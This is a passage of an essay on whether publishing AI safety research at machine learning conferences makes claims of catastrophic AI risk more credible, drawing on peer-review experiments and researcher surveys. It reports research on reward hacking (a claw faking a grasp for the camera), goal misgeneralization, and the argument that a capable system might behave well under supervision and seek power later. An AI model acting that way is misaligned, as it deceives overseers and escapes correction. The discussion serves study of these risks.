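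In the 2017 experiment, people compared clips of the learning system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and a neural network learned a reward that would explain their choices. The system trained to maximize that predicted reward and never received the game's score or any other reward written by a programmer. As its behaviour changed, people compared new clips and the network updated its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

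With about 700 human comparisons, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned to play most of the Atari games the researchers tried, but it often did worse than a system trained on the score. The researchers also used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, with about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

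The introduction cites Bostrom and *Concrete Problems* in a sentence about systems whose objectives do not match human values, and the paper then turns to reinforcement learning. Reviewers did not need to share the concern, because the method was useful in itself. It let people train a system to do things that are easy to recognize but hard to specify, and companies later used it to train chatbots. So premise 4 holds for at least one problem on the list. People motivated partly by catastrophic risk did research they thought would help, and one of the field's main conferences published it, most likely for its technical merits.

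### A paper that states the catastrophic argument

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is itself much harder to get through review. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) tried to restate it in terms that deep learning researchers would accept. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of tasks. They assumed that developers would train it much as they trained the chatbots of the time, first on large amounts of data and then with human feedback.

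Human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the person giving it. In the human-preferences research, a system that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. A more capable system that understood how its training worked could cheat only when it predicted that its supervisors would not notice.

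Training could also leave a system with the wrong goal. In one toy environment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting keys always helped. When the researchers later provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Ngo and colleagues then argued that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any ambitious goal. A system that had such a goal and understood its own situation would have reason to behave well while its supervisors could still change it, and to seek power afterwards. It could tell that training was over from distributional shift, a change in the inputs it receives. *Concrete Problems* had illustrated the same kind of shift with a robot washing somebody's pet.

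The paper grew out of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a 2022 report that Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, posted on online forums as an introduction for people who knew machine learning. He and his co-authors submitted a version to ICML 2023, which rejected it. Ngo's account of the decision survives in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on SneerClub, a Reddit forum that mocks the community around Yudkowsky's writings. Ngo had said on Twitter that ICML allowed position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. But ICML told the authors that their key concerns were too "speculative" and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The reviewers seem to have liked the paper, and the objection seems to have come from the chair who made the final decision.

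The chair's complaint was similar to the one Amodei and colleagues had made in 2016 about discussions of superintelligence. People could also reasonably disagree with it. According to the SneerClub thread, ICML's criteria called for judging results by how far authors had objectively established them "and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". Most naturally read, this would allow a paper to be accepted for its potential alone. The thread's author thought the rejection was plainly right, and described the submission as an attempt to dress up a science-fiction myth in technical language and obtain ICML's approval for it. This critic of the credibility rationale agreed with its proponents that acceptance would be very valuable.

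ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, by which time the abstract was more cautious. In the version that SneerClub quoted in 2023, the authors promised to outline how misaligned AGI might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. The abstract in ICLR's proceedings has no such sentence and ends with the warning that these systems would be hard to align and might appear aligned when they were not. An appendix describes how they might gain control of "key levers of power". The abstract of the revised 2025 preprint includes the claim about human control, so the authors had not given it up.

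Ngo and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, after ICML's submission deadline. It correctly answered 85% of questions about its own architecture and training, and judged with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been part of its training data. These modest tests indicate that a model can use facts about itself when asked, but not that it would use them unprompted to deceive a supervisor. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only whether the model could spot text from outside its first stage of training.

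The accepted version openly defends speculation in a short section on "pre-formal conjectures". The authors argue that researchers should analyse severe risks before they can observe or formalize them cleanly, partly because AI systems can gain new abilities with little warning. They also write that they "mainly contribute conceptual analysis of existing findings", which they say is typical of position papers at ICLR. This seems to be a response to a reviewer who had asked for new results.

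ICLR published a paper whose main text calls the deployment of power-seeking AGI "an unacceptable risk" and refers to accidents that could threaten human civilization. It is hard to say how much the revisions helped, because the paper had gone to a different conference with different reviewers, and many prominent AI researchers had publicly endorsed concern about extinction during 2023. Chance matters too. Even the hostile SneerClub poster conceded that acceptance at such conferences "can be a crapshoot even for good research".

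### What the conferences have accepted since

ICML soon gave position papers more prominence. In 2024 it gave a best-paper award to one on whether models that learn from huge amounts of public web data protect the privacy of the people in it. The same session included a proposal that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their products for safety in the public interest. By 2025, position papers had their own track (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025).

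Safety research also began to win the main prizes. *You should go to ML conferences*, an essay for AI safety readers on the forum LessWrong, counts about a third of the best papers at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. One of the 2024 winners, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, returned to scalable oversight and studied how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. This is the same problem as the robot with the phones and sweet wrappers, but with a much more capable robot. Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

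Conferences also added alignment to their categories. ICLR 2025 listed it first in the name of a submission subject area that also covered fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. AAAI, a large general AI conference, held a special track on AI alignment in 2026.

These labels cover a lot of research that has little to do with catastrophe. One way to sort the papers is to ask how much each would matter if advanced AI turned out to pose no catastrophic danger. The privacy paper would matter just as much. So would an ICML 2025 position paper, selected for a talk, which argued that AI safety should prioritize the future of work. The debate paper would be less urgent, but its method might still help people check answers they cannot verify themselves. Ngo and colleagues' paper would lose nearly all its relevance.

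LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026) reports that Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the 2026 prize for position papers by arguing that alignment methods can easily become tools of censorship and manipulation. Their examples include Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's attempts to steer the answers of his chatbot, Grok. On the paper's website, *Censors toolkit*, they say they are concerned with people who deliberately misuse these methods, not with an AI system that pursues wrong goals of its own. Someone counting award-winning papers with "alignment" in the abstract would treat theirs as a success for the people who had worried about catastrophe in 2015, even though it warns about tools those people helped to develop.

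Some researchers in the field want clearer terms. One paper in ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) argues that authors should separate alignment as a high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments, and state the non-technical commitments behind their idea of alignment.

Machine learning conferences have accepted papers about catastrophe itself. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared in ICML's 2025 position track. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour, even if no system ever tries to seize power. In 2021 Hendrycks had kept existential risk largely implicit to avoid putting academics off, and in 2023 ICML had found Ngo's concerns too speculative. However, reviewers for a position track judge a paper partly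 on whether it would start a worthwhile discussion, so accepting one is weaker evidence that they agree with it than accepting an experimental paper is that the experiment is sound.

Researchers outside the AI safety forums can also publish ideas that first appeared there. *You should go to ML conferences* reports the impression that mainstream conceptual research trails the forums by one to five years and almost never cites them, often because the researchers do not know the earlier work exists. The essay recommends turning some forum posts into conference papers, especially those that explain the limits of safety methods other researchers are likely to develop.

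Others are building their own venue. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a journal for alignment research and lists Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, among the people involved. The plan suggests that some alignment researchers still find the big conferences a poor fit for part of their work, although they may also want reviewers who know the subject.

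## Does credit for a paper carry over to the claim of catastrophic risk?

Conferences now publish a good deal of safety research, including a few papers about catastrophe itself. But the credibility argument also depends on premise 5, the transfer assumption, which is that the standing people earn with ordinary technical papers carries over to the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Any transfer starts when somebody learns that a conference has accepted a paper, so it matters how much people can learn from an acceptance.

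### How much an acceptance reveals

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an experiment they had run as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

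The conference ran a larger version of the experiment in 2021, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Two committees choosing at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers. So reviewers could detect quality to some extent, but luck still played a large part. The results were close to those of 2014, and the conference's growth had not visibly made its decisions more arbitrary.

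The 50.6% figure makes reviewing look worse than it is. Both committees rejected 462 of the papers, and authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the first reviews. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had about a 49% chance of accepting it, compared with 15% if the first had not. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the disputed papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. The experiment may also slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper.

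Luck matters even more for honours. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three. Best-paper awards are probably no more predictable, which is a reason not to give too much weight to how many safety papers have won them.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to reviewers' personal opinions. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

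*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers would share, *b*ⱼ is how generous that reviewer is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. They estimated the variance of the shared part at 1.28 and of the personal part at 1.27. After correcting for generosity, then, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

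They also looked up the papers' citations over the following seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and urged the field to rely less on "top-tier" publications when judging individual researchers. The credibility argument is about attention, which citations measure, though they don't measure correctness.

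An acceptance is therefore decent evidence that a paper is not bad, but weak evidence that it is among the best. Given these figures, ICML's rejection of Ngo and colleagues' paper and ICLR's later acceptance of it would be unsurprising even if the paper had not changed.

### Reviewing in 2025 and 2026

The conferences have kept growing. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions. That is more than thirteen times as many as NIPS received in 2015. ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of its submissions and needed 17,886 reviewers.

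It is uncertain whether decisions have become more random. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR to estimate that a second committee would have reversed the decision on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no robust trend, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. These are exploratory figures from a preprint by an independent researcher, and the method seems to underestimate disagreement. When Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees had disagreed on about 26.6%.

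The reviews themselves may have got worse. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used a language model to grade ICLR reviews from 1 to 5 for signs of analysis. The average was 3.03 in 2021 and 2022, 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. The share of reviews that the model classed as closer to intuition than analysis rose from 11% to 35%. The drop coincided with the arrival of chatbots, but the paper also lists changes in who reviews, conference policy and scale as possible causes. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found that reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS differed little from year to year on at least one measure.

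Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in this result, but it also ran the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reported that it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

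Conferences also accept work that turns out to be wrong. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, argues that conferences sometimes highlight flawed or even fraudulent research. Its authors admit that they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques is scarce.

Acceptance in 2026 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that experts read a paper carefully. This does not affect papers from 2015–2020, which went through review before reviewers had chatbots. A conference's prestige also depends on what people believe about its reviewing, so it could keep that prestige for years after its reviews got worse.

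### A worked example

Suppose that reviewing works reasonably well. How far should an acceptance change anyone's mind about catastrophe? All the numbers in this example are invented.

A professor knows nothing about an author and thinks there is a 0.50 chance that the author is competent. A conference accepts a competent author's paper with probability 0.35 and another author's with probability 0.10. The professor hears that the conference has accepted this author's paper, and should now believe in the author's competence with probability

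(0.50 × 0.35) / (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.175 / 0.225 ≈ 0.78.

A second acceptance, if independent of the first, would raise this to about 0.92, so several acceptances can build a solid reputation even though the process is noisy.

The professor also puts the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.05. The accepted robustness paper shows how to make an image classifier harder to fool. Reviewers are just as likely to accept it whether or not advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so the acceptance gives the professor no reason to revise the 0.05, and neither would ten more papers like it.

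Suppose the professor learns that the author takes the catastrophic risk seriously. If the professor thinks such an author is twice as likely to hold this view when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds of the claim double from 1:19 to 2:19, and its probability rises from 0.05 to 2/21, or about 0.095. But if the author would have expressed the same worry whether or not the claim was true, the professor has learned nothing about the risk, and the probability should stay at 0.05.

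The rise to 0.095 overstates what the paper contributes, because the professor might have given the author's opinion some weight without it. Suppose a competent author would voice concern with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, while any other author would voice it with probability 0.3 either way. If the professor heard the concern from a stranger with a 0.50 chance of being competent, the professor's probability for the claim would rise from 0.05 to about 0.073. If the speaker had an accepted paper, and so a 0.78 chance of being competent, it would rise to about 0.086. The acceptance adds little more than one percentage point.

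Even that point depends on the generous assumption that skill at machine learning brings good judgement about the long-term future of AI. Someone can be excellent at training image classifiers and have no special insight into whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. To the extent that the professor sees these as separate skills, the paper adds even less to the credibility of the claim of catastrophic risk.

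Several authors' opinions are stronger evidence than one author's if they were formed independently. If three independent opinions each doubled the odds, together they would raise the professor's probability from 0.05 to about 0.30. But if three people got their worry from the same book and went into machine learning because of it, their opinions are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. This is a problem for the credibility argument, whose proponents encouraged people who were already worried to publish. An observer who knows that their concern came before their expertise has little reason to think they learned it from that expertise. The opinion of a sceptic who became worried after studying the question would be much stronger evidence.

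The arithmetic shows how a careful observer should reason. Real people may well be less careful, and trust a colleague's other opinions because they admire the colleague's papers. Only evidence can show whether ML researchers do this.

### What conference authors liked to read

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested introductory texts about AI safety on 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The researchers rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

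Across the three ratings, they liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt best. Steinhardt was the ML researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy and helped write *Concrete Problems*. A talk by Gates and an essay by the ML researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, and liked one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith least. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked for Open Philanthropy, and their essays were popular with people who already worried about AI.

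Participants wrote that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence. Some disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions and more published papers that people could forward to ML researchers. This fits the credibility argument well, since ML researchers do seem to listen more readily to other ML researchers who use the field's own terms.

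Readers of the results soon objected that Steinhardt's series is mainly about how AI systems change in unexpected ways as they grow, and discusses AI risk only in part of the last of its four posts. Participants may have liked it because it did not ask them to believe anything outlandish. An article unrelated to AI risk could have won on these questions. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who had watched Gates's talk would at least know the main arguments for catastrophe.

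The talk is also the best answer to the objection, because it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came joint second. So the participants did not simply mark down everything that mentioned extinction. But Gates had also written the survey, as the participants probably knew, and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this made much difference, because they had criticized the materials freely.

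Gates and Burns also did not separate the effect of a text from the effect of its author's name. Another reader suggested keeping the texts the same and swapping the names, so that a famous ML researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. That experiment would come close to testing whether credit for a paper carries over to the claim of catastrophic risk. Gates thought it would probably never happen, for lack of money and access to researchers.

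The mild texts may work slowly. A researcher who spends a few months thinking about how large models surprise their designers may then listen to the argument about catastrophe, or even arrive at it alone. This delayed version of the transfer assumption is plausible, but the survey measured immediate reactions, and Gates acknowledged having no data on what researchers came to think afterwards.

One reader defended the mild texts along these lines, which alarmed another, who worried that people would choose arguments for their persuasiveness rather than their truth. The same worry applies to the credibility argument, because good robustness papers would make a false alarm look respectable just as easily as a true one. A careful observer who knows why the papers were published will discount them for that reason.

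### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a larger group what they knew about safety and what they believed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part, about 10%. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

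Many participants hardly knew the field's basic ideas. Instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and resources help with almost any goal, is central to Ngo and colleagues' argument, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight the figure was 58%, and 63% among academics, even though *Concrete Problems* had listed the topic in 2016 and NIPS had published a paper on it in 2017. Many of the participants had published at that same conference. This is a reason to doubt that conference papers spread ideas, though participants may have known the work under another name, such as learning from human feedback.

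Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

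The correlation cannot show that familiarity with alignment leads to concern about AI. Such an effect would help the credibility argument, because papers could make researchers more familiar with alignment. Someone who is already worried about AI has a reason to read about alignment, so concern may lead to familiarity instead. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about the risk as part of their job, and even a few of them could produce much of the pattern in so small a sample. People interested in safety may also have been more willing to answer the email. And the correlation is weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers about overstated risks.

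Field also ran an experiment, which is better for finding causes. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after reading. One text was an excerpt in which Russell explains the fear of misaligned AI. Another was by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several new technologies in 2000, and a third was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expected very capable AI soon. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a magazine article about the misuse of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

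Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which agrees with what Gates and Burns had found about respected authors, but it did not noticeably change their minds. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of seeing safety papers at conferences. Even so, the only randomized result available does not support the idea that a credible author quickly makes the claim credible.

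In the survey, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both statements. A person can think that somebody ought to study a danger and also think that the people who study it exaggerate. A proponent who measured success by the 77% alone would therefore overlook participants who accept the topic but think the claim is overstated.

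### Papers, preprints and blog posts

The credibility argument assumes that conference papers give people a kind of standing they could not easily get another way. People who already worried about catastrophe argued about this among themselves after David Krueger, an ML researcher in a university computer science department, published a short online post about his conversations with safety researchers outside academia.

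Krueger had told the safety researchers to write up their work properly and submit it to ML venues. They answered that this sounded like a lot of work and that they were already talking to everyone they wanted to talk to. He replied that they were missing people they did not know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that ML researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They conceded the point, but said they did not know how to write ML papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders could read and assess. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them.

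The main reply came from someone who had worked on alignment full-time for two years and had published no peer-reviewed papers about it. He agreed that people worried about catastrophe should explain their ideas to the ML community, but denied that this required a conference. Anyone able to write an ML paper could write a blog post in the same language, without the jargon of the safety forums. He thought the post would have a comparable chance of reaching ML researchers, since few people read most conference papers. An author who wanted the gravity of an academic paper and something others could cite could get both from a preprint, in much less time than peer review takes.

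His work overlapped with neuroscience, and he thought far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. One of Krueger's supporters replied that he was unusually energetic about approaching people and had a PhD, and that a young researcher without one would struggle to get a hearing without some record that strangers could check. The supporter, who wrote for both journals and forums, agreed that preprints were a good place to start, although they attract less criticism than submitted papers.

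Another participant had shown forum articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others could not judge the articles because nothing in them connected to code or mathematics. The second complaint supports the critic, since a preprint in ordinary ML style would address it. The first supports Krueger, because an unknown author would still be unknown after posting a preprint, whereas a conference acceptance gives strangers some reason to start reading.

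Both sides can be right about different people. *Concrete Problems* didn't need a conference because several of its authors already had reputations, earned largely through peer-reviewed papers on other subjects. A preprint or even a blog post is enough for researchers in that position. Newcomers can use peer review to gain the standing that gets their blog posts read. The critic's proposal works best for people who have already done what Krueger recommends or who have some other credential.

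Krueger and his critic discussed whose work gets read, but neither offered evidence that ML researchers who read a safety paper, in whatever form, come to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Which kinds of standing carry over

An author's standing carries over best to their next piece of work. Conferences exist to make this happen, and the reviewing experiments suggest that they do it fairly well once someone has published several papers.

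Credit for a paper carries over fairly well to its topic. Researchers who see capable colleagues working on reward hacking have reason to think the subject contains real problems, and an accepted paper is direct evidence that someone could make progress on one of them. The 77% in Field's survey is compatible with this, but the survey came after prominent scientists publicly warned about extinction in 2023, so conference papers may have had little to do with the result.

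The credibility of a research topic lends little support to the claim of catastrophic risk. An accepted robustness paper shows that robustness is a workable research problem, which would be true whether or not AI threatened anyone's survival. A respected author's opinion about the risk can carry some weight, but only if the author states it, and it carries the most weight when it does not appear to be why the author entered the field.

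Some papers bear directly on the claim of catastrophic risk, so they can support it without assuming that credit carries over. Ngo and colleagues argued that a capable system might behave well only while its supervisors could still change it. If they are right, an experiment is more likely to find a model doing this in conditions close to ordinary use. Such a finding would give a sceptic a reason to take the claim more seriously, whatever the researchers' reputation. Peer review has the smaller role of giving the sceptic some assurance that the experiment is sound.

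The transfer assumption is more believable if a good reputation only gets people a hearing, and they then have to persuade with their arguments. An ML researcher who would delete a stranger's email about extinction might listen to the same argument over dinner from someone whose papers they admire. If the argument is good, being heard could matter far more than the percentage point or so that reputation adds on its own. But someone still has to make the argument, and Hendrycks and his co-authors largely left it out of their 2021 paper.

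## Reduced stigma among AI researchers

A researcher whose papers are taken seriously may still keep quiet about AI catastrophe for fear of looking foolish or losing a job. Proponents of the credibility argument hoped that safety papers would reduce this stigma, the social or career penalty for voicing a view, which is different from disagreement with the view itself.

Baum (2016) wrote that AI experts were divided over superintelligent computers. One group wanted action now because the potential harm was so great, while the other thought the fear speculative and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. Robert Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, went beyond disagreement and wrote of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered that AI researchers themselves had begun the work he was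 attacking, and that some had testified on a panel he chaired. Atkinson's insult gave young researchers a reason to avoid the subject without offering evidence that the worry was mistaken.

A paper that removes stigma helps only researchers who are already worried about AI risk but afraid to say so. Those who keep quiet because the argument has not convinced them will stay quiet no matter how respectable the topic becomes.

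### How concern can stay hidden

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a group can fail to act although nearly all its members are willing to. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, a hundred people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

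In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how people misstate what they want because they expect others to punish them for telling the truth. Their silence makes the accepted view look more popular than it is, which discourages others from speaking up. Kuran had already used this idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised even people who had longed for it.

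Suppose ten AI researchers privately worry about catastrophe, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. Two of them need one other person to speak first, and the remaining eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine. Since everyone is waiting for someone else, nobody speaks, and each of them may conclude that the other nine are unconcerned.

Then someone publishes a safety paper at a respected conference. Researchers who can cite it look a little less eccentric, and every threshold falls by one. Two researchers now have a threshold of 0, so they speak. This prompts the two whose thresholds are now 1 and 2 to speak as well. Two more join in each round until all ten have spoken without any of them changing their mind about AI.

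In another group of ten, two researchers have thresholds of 1 and the other eight have thresholds of 5. The same paper lowers these to 0 and 4. The two speak, but the other eight stay silent because each needs four others to speak first. The paper lowered everyone's threshold by 1 in both groups, but ten people spoke in the first group and only two in the second. Nobody measured the thresholds of ML researchers in 2016, so we can't tell from the model which group they resembled.

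The example also assumes that the paper makes concern about catastrophe easier to voice. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely left extinction out of their 2021 paper, and a reader who did not notice the concern would not have seen anyone new voicing it. The online essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and tend to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker does. If this also applies to papers, one that avoids mentioning extinction could even raise thresholds by suggesting that worried researchers themselves consider the subject unfit for print. But the essay is about conversation, and a paper gives its readers far fewer social cues.

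### Whether researchers were hiding anything in 2016

In early 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues spoke in confidence with AI researchers, who therefore had less reason than usual to hide their views. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Kuran's account predicts this kind of gap between what people are thought to believe and what they say in private.

Some likely sceptics had declined to talk to Karnofsky. He spoke to only a couple of highly sceptical people, and ten of the 35 conversations he requested had not taken place. Even if all ten would have been with strong sceptics, the total would be only about twelve of the 35, or a third. The other biases are harder to quantify. Karnofsky's team chose whom to approach, and researchers had a reason to sound encouraging to a funder that was about to start spending money in their field.

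A bigger problem for the idea of hidden concern is that most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, so they had no opinion to hide. A good paper would have to start them thinking about it, which the threshold model does not cover. Karnofsky did see some signs of unadvertised interest. Several private laboratories had told him informally that they were interested in the risks, and many strong academics had applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants.

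An earlier survey found considerable concern before ML conferences had published much about safety. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016, short version 2014), Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. However, they recruited many of the experts at conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were more likely than most to have thought about the subject.

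### What conference authors told surveys

Private surveys are better evidence of hidden opinion than public statements, because respondents risk little by being honest. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed a similar group for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both teams asked in all five surveys whether AI safety research should have higher priority.

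| When | Whose authors | Answers | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 47–49% |
| September–October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| Summer 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052 | 10% | 72% |

The 2019 row is from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are from AI Impacts. The 2016 figure is a range because Zhang and colleagues reported 47% in their preprint and 49% in a shorter version the following year.

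Nearly all the increase came between 2016 and 2019, when the definition of safety research also changed. In 2016, AI Impacts defined it as research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and listed work on long-term existential risks as an example. Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Hardly anyone in machine learning opposes making AI systems more robust, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the new definition might explain the difference.

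The later surveys make this less likely. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) matched those of 2016 and 2022, and the figure in the later surveys was still about 70%, so a good part of the rise was probably real.

It is less clear what kind of safety research respondents wanted more of. Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen problems over the next ten years. The researchers' top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated value alignment, which the survey defined as AI being safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, as less important than the American public did. Researchers who called for more safety research in 2019 may have meant work on problems such as bias in software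 that advises judges on bail.

The AI Impacts surveys also asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, the mean of the 2,704 answers in 2023 was 9%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, cites the 38% of respondents in 2023 who put the chance at 10% or more.

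Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for 2023, from 1,321 answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% can double the median.

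Wording can change these figures a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming business as usual. But the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and the stock market can lose more than that in a bad week.

The falling response rate is a more serious problem. Nine out of ten people did not respond to the invitation in 2024, and those who did may have been more interested in AI risk. Self-selection can have a large effect. When a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question before a public event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5%. An emailed survey is much less selective than a public event, but nobody knows by how much.

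Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had fewer influential papers than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but saw no evidence of worrying bias. Their comparison could not show whether non-respondents cared less about safety. AI Impacts doubted that its 2024 sample included enough people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on. It had also expanded from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, so its later samples come from a somewhat different population.

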